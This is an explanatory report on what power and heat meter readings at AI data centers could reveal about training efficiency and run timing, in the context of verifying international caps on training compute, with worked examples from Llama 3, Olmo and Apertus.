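# What electricity and cooling readings from AI data centers reveal about hardware efficiency

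## What the meters measure and what operators want to protect

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that use electricity to do arithmetic and give off heat. Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both draw enough power to show up on a site's electricity meter and in the warm air or water that leaves its cooling plant. Under several proposals for international agreements on AI, an outside party would read meters and heat sensors, without access to the software, to check that nobody is training with more computation than the agreement allows. Operators have reason to accept this monitoring only if the readings reveal little else.

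The argument for outside checks comes largely from arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI work when it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs, because it would fall behind if it alone held back. One common limit caps the computation that goes into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. From October 2023 to January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that would prohibit runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

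The verifier is the party that checks, and the operator is the company or state that runs the data center. The verifier may be a foreign government, in which case a rival receives any other information the check reveals. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, give this kind of exposure as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol. Inspectors would have had to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including its trade secrets.

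### Where a verifier can take a reading

Electricity reaches a chip in stages, and a verifier can put a meter at any of them. A meter at the grid connection covers the whole site, including chips, cooling and lights. Inside the building, separate meters can measure the supply to a hall, a rack (a cabinet of servers), a single server or a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI runs.

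Each step closer to the chips removes a source of error but costs more. A meter on the whole site also registers network equipment and cooling, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the verifier must estimate and subtract that share. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a data center, while precise readings of individual chips may require servers redesigned to include a measuring component between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect the meters that an agreement could realistically add to existing sites to sit at the rack or at the facility's input and take about ten readings a second.

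The timing of a meter's readings matters as much as the meter's location. Power is the rate of electricity use, in watts, and energy is power added up over time, in joules or kilowatt-hours. A meter's sampling rate is the number of readings it gives per second (hertz), and its averaging window is the length of time it averages power over for each reading. A meter with a fifteen-minute window averages out any pattern that repeats every second, even if the pattern was sharp at the chip.

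Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so heat measurements provide much the same information as electricity readings, but more slowly and in less detail. A verifier could measure the heat in the cooling water, with a thermal camera beside the rack or, less precisely, from infrared images of the roof.

Chips also report their own power, temperature and activity. This on-chip telemetry is inexpensive and detailed, but it passes through hardware and software that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, want to avoid this weakness by using off-chip meters, which the verifier owns and the operator's software cannot alter.

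### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, each of which handles one batch of data. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work out how to change each weight to improve the predictions. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Each chip has seen only part of the batch, so the chips then exchange these corrections, called gradients, and add them up. Finally, they update the weights.

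Power rises and falls with this cycle. It is high during the forward and backward passes, when the arithmetic units are busy, and drops during the exchange, when many of them wait for the network. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before continuing, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls nearly together, and the swings can show up at the building's meter. Kimpson and colleagues put the rate at about one cycle per second. In their simulation, which uses values from research on grid stability, the busy phase fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power in the quiet phase averages about 30 percent below the peak. These figures are model inputs, not readings from a facility. Engineers also try to run the exchange while the chips are still calculating, and the more the two overlap, the smaller the drop in power should be.

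The step rate, the number of steps per second, interests a verifier because training has one and most other work does not. It would also interest a competitor. According to Kimpson and colleagues, it depends on the size of the model, the size of the batch, how the operator has split the work among chips, the network between them and the chips themselves. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can also cut it by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Because so many factors affect the step rate, it is hard to infer any one of them from it, though an outsider who already knows most of them can more easily work out the rest.

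Inference, by contrast, draws power irregularly. A model first reads the whole request (prefill), which takes a short burst of heavy arithmetic, and then produces its answer one word fragment at a time (decode), which draws less power. Requests arrive at irregular moments, and the serving software adds and removes them at every decoding step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model inference as fluctuations across a broad band of frequencies, with brief pulses for the prefills. They based the model on how serving software schedules work and chose the sizes of the fluctuations themselves.

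### What an operator would rather not show

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations per second that a training run needs, divided by the most that its chips could perform. In an invented example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, train a model with 100 billion weights on 8 million word fragments per second. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The run then needs 4.8 × 10^18 operations per second and the chips could perform 10^19, so the MFU is 48 percent.

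Baker and colleagues write that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and that about 50 percent is common in training. Higher utilization is commercially valuable because an operator at 50 percent finishes the same run with a fifth fewer chip-hours than a rival at 40 percent. It also has political value. Baker and colleagues' accounting would assume efficient use of the chips, so the verifier might have to help an honest but inefficient operator raise its utilization. They concede that this would be technology transfer, but add that the possible gains are limited. A leak through a meter would transfer knowledge from the operator instead, and less of it, because a rival who learned the operator's utilization would not learn how to achieve it.

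Many training programs save memory by computing some results twice. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts the repeated computations, but MFU does not. Because the repeats use electricity, a power reading is evidence about HFU, and estimating MFU from HFU requires knowledge of the software.

Energy per operation is the number of joules a chip spends on one arithmetic operation. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues write power as P = r × F + P0, where r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second and P0 is everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. The value of r changes with the chip's voltage, the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number), where the numbers are stored and even the values being multiplied. Measurements on an older generation of chip technology range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation for arithmetic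 and on-chip memory access. The operator sets most of these factors and an off-chip meter shows none of them, so the same wattage could come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones. This ambiguity makes a verifier's job harder, but it gives some protection to an operator worried about revealing its MFU.

We can only infer what a rival would gain from the figure itself. Energy per operation determines how much computing a grid connection of a given size can support, and an unusually low value could point to a new chip or a more compact number format.

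Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 megawatts to deliver 100 to its computers. PUE measures the efficiency of the cooling and power distribution, and an outsider can use it to estimate the computers' power draw from the site's total. It is probably less commercially sensitive than MFU, and Google, for example, publishes its averages.

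A parallelism strategy is how an operator splits a training run among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. Other strategies divide the model itself. Splitting it by layer means chips pass intermediate results from one to the next, while splitting within layers means several chips share one multiplication. Large runs combine these methods, and each combination produces different traffic and waiting times. Finding a good combination takes expensive experiments, and the choice largely determines the MFU, so competitors would presumably like to see it.

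### Why proponents call power and heat unintrusive

The word covers two claims, one of which is about permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the access they need, and place energy monitoring and remote sensing, which includes infrared imaging, among those "requiring minimal or no access" from the suspected state. They suggest that a government could get grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Their main example of an invasive method is on-site inspections. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, likewise describes off-chip signals as measurable "without the operator's cooperation". That description fits a reading taken from the public grid better than it fits the probe in Kimpson's experiment, which was on the supply of a single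 GPU, where an installer could reach it only from inside a data center.

The other claim is about content. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call power consumption a "non-invasive" measure, though they doubt that it can identify what a chip is doing when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive. Their study came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted. In its 2026 *Summary* of the study, MIRI asks for checks that "don't expose the code, weights, or training data" and lists power draw among the external signals that could help. Rahman and Tajdari go furthest, calling their signals "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the readings capture physical effects of computation without access to weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as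 the batch size).

"Unintrusive" fairly describes how a meter collects its readings, but somebody may still be able to infer details from them that operators want to protect. One of the nine on-chip signals that Rahman and Tajdari collect is GPU utilization, the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all, which is a cruder measure than MFU but related to it. Batch size is a hyperparameter, and it helps set the step rate. Earlier laboratory work, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, recovered model architectures and hyperparameters from physical emissions such as a GPU's magnetic field.

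### How governance reports rate power monitoring

Harack and colleagues come closest to rating how sensitive these readings are, and their rating depends on resolution. Coarse readings of electricity use, they write, "reveal very little about the computations that are being undertaken", although a map of a country's grid is itself sensitive. Under some conditions, an attacker can extract data through readings of one GPU taken a thousand times a second. Aggregated readings do not carry that danger, but they still allow an accurate estimate of the computing used. Harack and colleagues suggest protecting power data in the same way as training data and algorithms. Their main concern is state security. They acknowledge that corporate secrets raise a similar problem, which they say they do not explore fully.

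Baker and colleagues assessed each mechanism partly on confidentiality, which they define as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorized access. They extend this to corporate intellectual property in general, which would include engineering efficiency, though it is not one of the three named items. Their precautions suggest that they do not regard sensor logs as harmless. Both sides would vet the meters, and inspectors would examine them on site under the operator's supervision. However, the risk they spell out is that a sensor could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, not that its ordinary readings could reveal too much.

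Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size of facility each method stops working. They give no confidentiality rating and leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis. In their version, power monitoring means searching utility records for hidden sites, which is a narrower use than watching a known one.

### Four things a reading might leak

Harack and colleagues describe an ideal check that would prove compliance and reveal nothing else, so it would involve no tradeoff between transparency and security. Meters can be judged against that ideal. To show that it stayed under a cap on training, an operator needs to prove only the total computation, which is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the MFU, times the duration of the run. The commercially sensitive information is in these factors, and a verifier who has the operator's declared total and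 every factor except the MFU can calculate the average MFU by division, without fine-grained readings.

Utilization is therefore the first candidate for a leak, either through that division or from the power level itself, if the verifier can determine the energy per operation. Duration is simpler to infer, because a large run may show as a long stretch of high load with a beginning and an end. A competitor could use those dates to help estimate when the next model will arrive. Chip generation might show in a server's idle and peak power, or in the declared work a site does per kilowatt-hour. Inferring the parallelism strategy would require the depth and spacing of the power dips within a training step, which a fifteen-minute average does not show.

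## Total energy over a training run

The coarsest reading a verifier could take is the total electricity a data center used during a training run. A single total doesn't show steps or pulses in power use, so the verifier could draw conclusions only from its size.

### One reading and two unknowns

Adding up both sides of the power equation, P = r × F + P0, over the whole run gives

E = rC + E0

where E is the total energy, C is the total number of operations and E0 is the energy that went into everything else (the overhead). The energy per operation, r, is now an average over all the operations in the run.

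Suppose the verifier knows the overhead exactly and finds that arithmetic used one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. That is enough energy for 3.6 × 10^18 operations at 1 picojoule each, or half as many at 2 picojoules each. The reading is consistent with both, and with any other combination of operation count and energy per operation that has the same product. A second reading from another day doesn't determine which combination is correct, because the chips may have been doing work with a different r. In practice, the overhead is uncertain too.

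More frequent readings may not help much with this question. Kimpson and colleagues point out in their paper on covert compute that if r and the overhead can vary freely within their ranges, a detailed power trace contains no information about total computation beyond its sum. Real chips are more constrained (their power can change only so fast, for example), so a verifier who models those limits could probably learn somewhat more from the trace.

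### Energy per operation on an A100

The more r varies, the more serious the problem is. Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. They had the chip multiply square matrices because multiplying two n × n matrices takes a known number of operations, 2n³. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location, ran each for about 1.5 seconds at a time, and read the energy from the chip's own counter.

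The combination that used the least energy was 8-bit integers that were all zero, at 0.786 picojoules per operation. The one that used the most was 32-bit numbers whose bits alternated so that as many as possible flipped from one number to the next. It took 19.5 picojoules per operation, about 25 times as much.

Changing only the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing only the data values changed it by a factor of 1.88, since a chip uses energy when bits flip. Switching between memory on the chip and the larger memory beside it changed the energy by a factor of only 1.04. This factor would probably be larger for other work, because matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it fetches, which spreads out the energy used for fetching. The researchers could not set the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage, on the computing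 cluster, but they estimate from device physics that voltage could add another factor of about 1.5.

Knowing the number format therefore removes most of a verifier's uncertainty. For 16-bit numbers, a common choice in training, the A100 still used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, so one kilowatt-hour of arithmetic could cover anywhere from 1.6 × 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^18 operations.

### How much work a reading leaves open

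Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, divided by the most the machine could compute in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.5, the machine could have done extra computation equal to half that maximum without the energy total looking suspicious. β can exceed 1 because the chip may run faster in a number format other than the declared one.

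The calculation assumes that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and in which format. The energy the verifier cannot assign with confidence is the spread in r multiplied by the declared operations, plus the spread in overhead (the idle A100 drew 60 to 101 watts, after allowing for meter error). Dividing that energy by the lowest measured energy per added operation gives a number of operations, capped at the machine's spare capacity. In the worst case, β is 1.16.

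This figure is an upper bound because it is calculated with every unknown at its least favorable value, and perhaps no real workload can combine them all. To get a lower bound, the researchers ran pairs of workloads that drew the same energy although one did more computation. The largest surplus of computation that passed the energy test was 0.41 machines' worth. The true worst case for this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16, which is a poor result for anyone hoping to enforce a cap on computation with an electricity meter alone.

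The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. It falls most when the verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy used. This lowers β to 0.34 if the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of those on the first, but the tests did not cover other chip models or cooling systems. The verifier must also know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of checking it from outside is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1.

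Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text in two configurations. It used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, several times more than the least energy-intensive synthetic arithmetic. If we assume that any undeclared work uses at least that much energy per operation, β falls to 0.071. A final assumption, that the chip was warm and loaded throughout, narrows the range of the overhead and lowers β to 0.059.

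| What the verifier knows or assumes (cumulative) | Upper bound on β |
| --- | --- |
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the measured Pythia layers | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

These results come from one model of chip, measured one chip at a time through the chip's own telemetry. A meter outside the chip would also measure the energy used by power conversion and cooling, which would widen the bound. Kimpson and colleagues leave extending the results from one chip to a whole facility as an open question.

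For an operator worried about secrets, how the 0.059 was obtained matters as much as the number itself. To re-run the declared work, a verifier needs the code and data, or a secure facility that handles them on its behalf. The check therefore loses the advantage of power meters, which don't require access to the code or data.

### Turning the equation round

So far the number of operations has been the unknown. Under a cap on training compute, however, the operator would declare that number, and the verifier would presumably know which chips the site contains. Dividing the energy by the declared operations then gives the run's average energy per operation, overhead included:

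E / C = r + E0 / C

A wasteful training run uses more joules per useful operation than an efficient one, so a total energy reading is evidence about efficiency, even though it is weak evidence about computation.

Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published most of the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-training (the main stage of training, on a huge body of text) took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) on up to 16,000 H100 GPUs. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours and a rated power of 700 watts per GPU. Multiplying the two gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules, which is about 2.05 picojoules per FLOP.

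According to NVIDIA, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit format for which the Llama Team reports its utilization. A chip that drew 700 watts at that speed would use 0.71 picojoules per operation. Llama's figure is 2.9 times as high, which implies an overall utilization of about 35 percent.

The 700 watts cancels out because it appears in both energy figures. The 35 percent is the number of operations performed divided by the maximum the chips could have performed in 30.84 million chip-hours, so a verifier who has only an energy reading must first convert it into chip-hours.

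### Checking the inputs

The Llama Team reports an MFU of 43 percent on 8,192 GPUs, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent for a stage with much longer texts. All three are above 35 percent, but they measure the chips' speed during training, whereas the chip-hours may also include time when training was stopped. At the 400 trillion operations per second that the team reports for each chip in the 41 percent configuration, all of pre-training would take 26.4 million GPU-hours. That leaves 4.4 million hours, or 14 percent of the total, unexplained. Interruptions must account for some of them, since the team lists 148 caused by faulty GPUs and 72 by GPU memory. The later stages of training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP figure excludes, may account for more, but the model card doesn't break down the hours.

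The operation count is also somewhat uncertain because it depends on the counting method. The usual rule of six operations per weight per token (a token is a word fragment) gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25, which matches the published total. That rule omits part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with others in the text. NVIDIA includes it and calculates 2.17 × 10^16 operations for every 8,192 tokens, or 4.13 × 10^25 for the whole run. (NVIDIA uses 16 for an architectural setting that the Llama Team gives as 8, but correcting this changes the total by only about 1 percent.) With NVIDIA's count, overall utilization rises from 35 to 38 percent. If the Llama Team's MFU figures also include attention, the gap between them and overall utilization is smaller than it first appeared.

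The difference between HFU and MFU probably matters little here, because the team reports training on texts of 8,000 tokens without activation checkpointing, which would have repeated computations.

The number format matters much more. An H100's peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit format, is twice its peak in BF16. A verifier who wrongly believed the run used FP8 would calculate a utilization of 17 percent instead of 35.

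A similar calculation for another public model shows how much estimated utilization depends on whether downtime is included. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained at a Swiss supercomputing center with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. It reports about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, excluding failures and downtime, and estimates that a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. If those GPUs have the same peak speed as an H100, utilization is 32 percent without downtime and 21 percent with it. A meter would also record the energy used during downtime, but idle chips draw less power, so a utilization estimate based on energy would probably fall between the two.

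### From a facility's energy to its utilization

The 21.6 gigawatt-hours for Llama was calculated from 700 watts per GPU rather than metered. The model card defines those 700 watts as peak capacity, and GPUs rarely draw exactly that. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives GPU-hours and data-center energy for Olmo 3, an open family of language models trained on H100s. It calculates data-center energy by multiplying GPU energy by 1.74 for the rest of the server equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. Reversing that calculation gives an average draw per GPU of about 613 watts while training the smaller base model, 647 watts for the larger one, and only about 406 watts in one of the later training stages. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) aims to reduce this kind of uncertainty about power draw with models of server power based on measurements.

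Suppose Llama's GPUs had averaged 650 watts at a site with Olmo's overheads. Each GPU would have accounted for 1,357 watts at the facility's meter, and the whole run for 41.9 gigawatt-hours. A verifier who had only the energy total and the declared operations would need to estimate the watts per GPU. The table shows the utilization the verifier would calculate from different estimates, all with the same factor of 1.74 for the servers.

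| Assumed GPU power | Assumed PUE | Facility watts per GPU | Calculated utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 W | 1.2 | 1,253 | 32% |
| 650 W | 1.2 | 1,357 | 35% |
| 700 W | 1.2 | 1,462 | 37% |
| 650 W | 1.5 | 1,697 | 43% |
| 700 W | 1.5 | 1,827 | 47% |

A PUE of 1.5 is within the normal range. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), on an Arabic language model, gives 1.35 and 1.5 for the two sites the model's developers used. A 10 percent error in the GPU power, the server factor or the PUE changes the calculated utilization by 10 percent of its value, so from 35 percent to about 31 or 38 percent. A verifier could eliminate the need for the PUE by placing a second meter behind the cooling plant, but smaller errors would remain. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Meta as reporting that midday heat affected the GPUs' voltage and clock frequency, and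 that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

The meter might also include electricity used for work other than the training run. Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, but pre-training used at most 16,000 of them, and an outsider would have to guess what the other 8,000 were doing.

A more basic difficulty is that GPU power depends on utilization, so an energy reading might not distinguish a run at 35 percent MFU from one at 54 percent, which NVIDIA's benchmark for this same model reaches on 2,304 H100s. If the chips drew 700 watts in both cases, the more efficient run would use 35 percent less energy per operation, which would be hard to miss. But if a chip had a fixed overhead of 100 watts and used 1.1 picojoules for each operation, it would draw 481 watts at 35 percent utilization and 687 watts at 54 percent. Its energy per operation would fall only from 1.39 to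 1.29 picojoules, or 7 percent, and the uncertainty in the PUE alone could hide that.

Real chips seem to lie somewhere between these cases. The Olmo figures show that power changes with the kind of work. *TokenJoule* (2026) presents a method for predicting the energy of training and inference. It compares A100 runs whose durations match to within 10 percent and finds that some used up to 6.6 times as much energy per GPU as others, because they did different amounts of work. To estimate utilization from energy, a verifier would need to know how power rises with utilization on the specific chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) tests such a relationship against hardware measurements, for training limited by the speed of arithmetic. The relationship is meant for predicting power from MFU in simulations, but a competitor could also use it to estimate MFU from power.

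### Compute accounting

An agreement could also bring utilization into the open through its own procedures. In an appendix on what they call compute accounting, Baker and colleagues ask how a verifier could confirm that declared work explains nearly all the computing a site has done. They give three options, two of which need only totals. (The third compares a workload's detailed power pattern with the pattern expected of it.)

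One option is to count chip-hours, for example with a meter on the power supply to each server. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared training should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier doesn't know the MFU and has to assume a high one. If it assumed a low one, an operator who achieved a higher MFU would have spare hours that nobody could account for. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar runs have achieved or on theoretical models, but accept that significant error would remain.

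The method would raise a false alarm if applied to Llama 3 405B. If the verifier used NVIDIA's operation count and assumed NVIDIA's benchmark MFU of 54 percent, the declared training would account for 21.5 million of the 30.8 million GPU-hours. The other 9.4 million, or 30 percent, would look like undeclared work. To explain the difference, Meta would have had to show how fast its chips really ran, how often the run broke down and how much time went into later stages, none of which the meter measures directly.

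The other option is to estimate operations from power by multiplying the power at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per joule, then adding up the results. Baker and colleagues write that this conversion is "not straightforward", for much the same reasons that Kimpson and colleagues later measured, but think it may be possible with small error for a known workload. The verifier might get several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving users, and the operator would then have to show the results of one of those workloads.

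Repeated computations also use power, so this option requires a limit on the ratio of HFU to MFU. The strictest limit would ban repeated computations, but Baker and colleagues expect a ban to make training substantially less efficient. A looser limit, set for each run, would require the operator to tell the verifier how its software manages memory. Inference normally has no repeated computations, so this problem rarely arises there.

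### Small tests of estimating operations from power

Outsiders already estimate training compute without meter readings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, multiplies chip time by peak speed and an assumed utilization. For one 2020 image model, it used 2,500 days on a V100 GPU, a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 30 percent, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The utilization is the least reliable of these numbers, and a power reading might replace the assumed value.

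One researcher has tested this on two small machines. The researcher ran training jobs with known operation counts to work out the energy per operation (r) and the overhead (E0) in E = rC + E0, then used those constants to estimate the operations (C) in new jobs from their energy (E). On a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small GPU, the average error over 21 training configurations was 4.5 percent, though that version also used readings of memory activity.

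The second machine had two linked V100s and ran 88 configurations. The median error was 15.1 percent with power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs as inputs. Using power alone reduced it to 12.9 percent, and a small neural network that used all the signals reached 10.4 percent. These errors are much smaller than one might expect from the A100 measurements, but the conditions were favorable. Each machine used a single number format, the jobs were similar and all kept the GPUs busy at least 80 percent of the time, and the power readings came from the machines' own sensors.

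When the researcher chose jobs to mislead the estimator on the V100s, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. A verifier trying to catch a violation has to plan for errors that large, but a competitor estimating a law-abiding operator's efficiency does not, because that operator has no reason to disguise its work. An error of 10 to 13 percent would be too large to distinguish an MFU of 38 percent from one of 41 percent, though it might be small enough to distinguish 35 percent from 54 percent if the competitor knew how the chip's power changes with utilization.

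## Power readings every fifteen minutes

Electricity suppliers commonly record a large customer's use as a series of fifteen-minute averages, though some use half-hour or hourly intervals. Fifteen-minute readings form a load curve with 96 points per day. Single training steps are too short to see in these averages, but anything that changes a site's power for much of an interval is visible.

### Who already has the readings

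The supplier needs the curve for billing, and grid operators, who balance supply and demand, also monitor the largest customers. In the United States, both can see a site's total load but not how it divides between computing, cooling and other equipment, according to *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, in which the policy group ARI argues for standard reporting. They may therefore be unable to tell a heatwave, which raises the cooling load, from the release of a popular model, which raises the computing load.

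Some AI developers rent space in colocation data centers, whose owners lease room and power to several companies. These landlords also have readings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often know little about the power use of individual racks or servers.

Governments mostly ask for annual figures. In the European Union, rules from 2023 and 2024 require most data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database once a year. Operators report their total energy use, how much of it went to computing equipment, and figures on water, waste heat and renewable energy. The European Commission can calculate PUE from the two energy figures. It publishes totals for each country and the whole EU, but keeps each site's figures confidential because they affect operators'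 commercial interests.

The United States is still preparing its own survey. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency said the topics included annual electricity use, PUE, on-site generation and data about servers, and that it planned a mandatory national survey afterwards (EIA, 2026).

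On November 27, EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, plans to start in 2027 and would publish only aggregate results. The agency has not yet said whether companies will have to answer, and the public can comment until January 26, 2027.

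Congress also passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, an existing survey of electric utilities, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). It also describes a newly approved federal rule under which utilities must enter customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. In July, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, had proposed its own registry, under which large users in 13 states could lose some of their power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Fifty megawatts is a high threshold for finding past training runs. At the 1,357 watts per GPU assumed in the previous section, Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster for Llama 3 would have drawn about 33 megawatts.

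An annual total cannot show when a run started or stopped. It could help with the calculation in the previous section, because an agency that receives both a site's energy use and its PUE doesn't have to guess the PUE. A government would have to get the load curve from the operator, the supplier or the grid operator.

### How closely operators guard the data

Researchers who want load curves usually have to construct them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national consumption from equipment shipments, models of each device's annual use and simulations of cooling systems. Vercellino and colleagues write that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads because they consider the data business-sensitive. They mention one exception, a power curve that several of these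 companies published for a large training site, but it covers only a few minutes and gives relative values instead of megawatts.

Companies seem to have become more secretive as AI became a business. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, observe that companies now release less about their hardware and metered energy, partly because the details of running the hardware became a potential competitive advantage. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, by some of the same researchers, adds that training has become so expensive that running a facility efficiently is a key source of advantage, and that public information about it has become scarce.

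For inference, the sensitive details include the mix of traffic and how the software groups requests. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) says that operators have strong incentives not to reveal these to utilities. The paper's software generates artificial load curves that an operator could share instead of its internal records, but there is no formal guarantee that these curves protect privacy.

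These explanations come from researchers, not from the companies that withhold the data. A company might also keep its load secret to protect its bargaining position when it buys electricity or land, so the secrecy alone does not prove that load curves contain engineering secrets. A lawsuit gives more direct evidence of what companies object to, though it comes from cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. The Texas Blockchain Council sued after EIA began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners in February 2024, arguing in part that some questions were about proprietary data. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any data it had collected, according to Utility Dive.

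### Starts, stops and restarts

If a large training run is the only job at a site, its start and end should be easy to see in a load curve. Even if an outsider can place each only to within one interval, the error in the duration of a 54-day run is at most 0.04 percent. The first reading above idle narrows the start time further. If it is 40 percent of the way from idle to full power, the run probably began six minutes before the interval ended.

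Changes in power draw might also show when a run moves from one stage to another. In the Olmo figures from the previous section, average draw per GPU fell from about 650 watts to about 406 watts in one later stage. A drop like this would still be visible in fifteen-minute averages if it lasted for hours or days.

Interruptions to training are harder to identify in the readings because many last less than fifteen minutes. No published study seems to have counted them from a real facility's meter, but measurements of a single server can be used to estimate the drop in power. Latif and colleagues tested an eight-GPU H100 server that drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.86 kilowatts when idle. A run on 16,384 GPUs would need 2,048 such servers, which would draw 16.2 megawatts in training and 3.8 megawatts at idle, excluding cooling and networking.

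Suppose the run stops for ten minutes and the servers idle in the meantime. If the whole stop falls within one interval, the reading is

(5 × 16.2 + 10 × 3.8) / 15 = 7.9 megawatts

which is 49 percent of the normal level. If the stop falls half in one interval and half in the next, both readings are 12.1 megawatts, or about 75 percent of normal. Any other position makes at least one of the readings lower than that, so a ten-minute stop always leaves at least one reading about a quarter below normal.

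| Length of the stop | Lowest reading, as a share of normal |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | about 99% |
| 1 minute | 95–97% |
| 10 minutes | 49–75% |
| 1 hour | 23% |

Short pauses would be hard to separate from ordinary variation, since cooling alone can change a site's load by a few percent. A ten-minute stop of a run this size would be easy to detect, and an outsider could estimate its length. The stop reduces energy use by about 2.1 megawatt-hours wherever it falls, and dividing that by the 12.4-megawatt drop gives ten minutes. Two five-minute stops in the same interval would give the same answer, though. The estimate also assumes that waiting servers draw as little power as idle ones, which may not be true if the chips stay active while they wait.

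Such a curve could contain hundreds of stops. During 54 days of pre-training Llama 3 405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for changes to the run, and the other 419 were unexpected. One failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta also reports that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. If that applies to the same 54 days, each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, so ten minutes is a plausible length for a stop.

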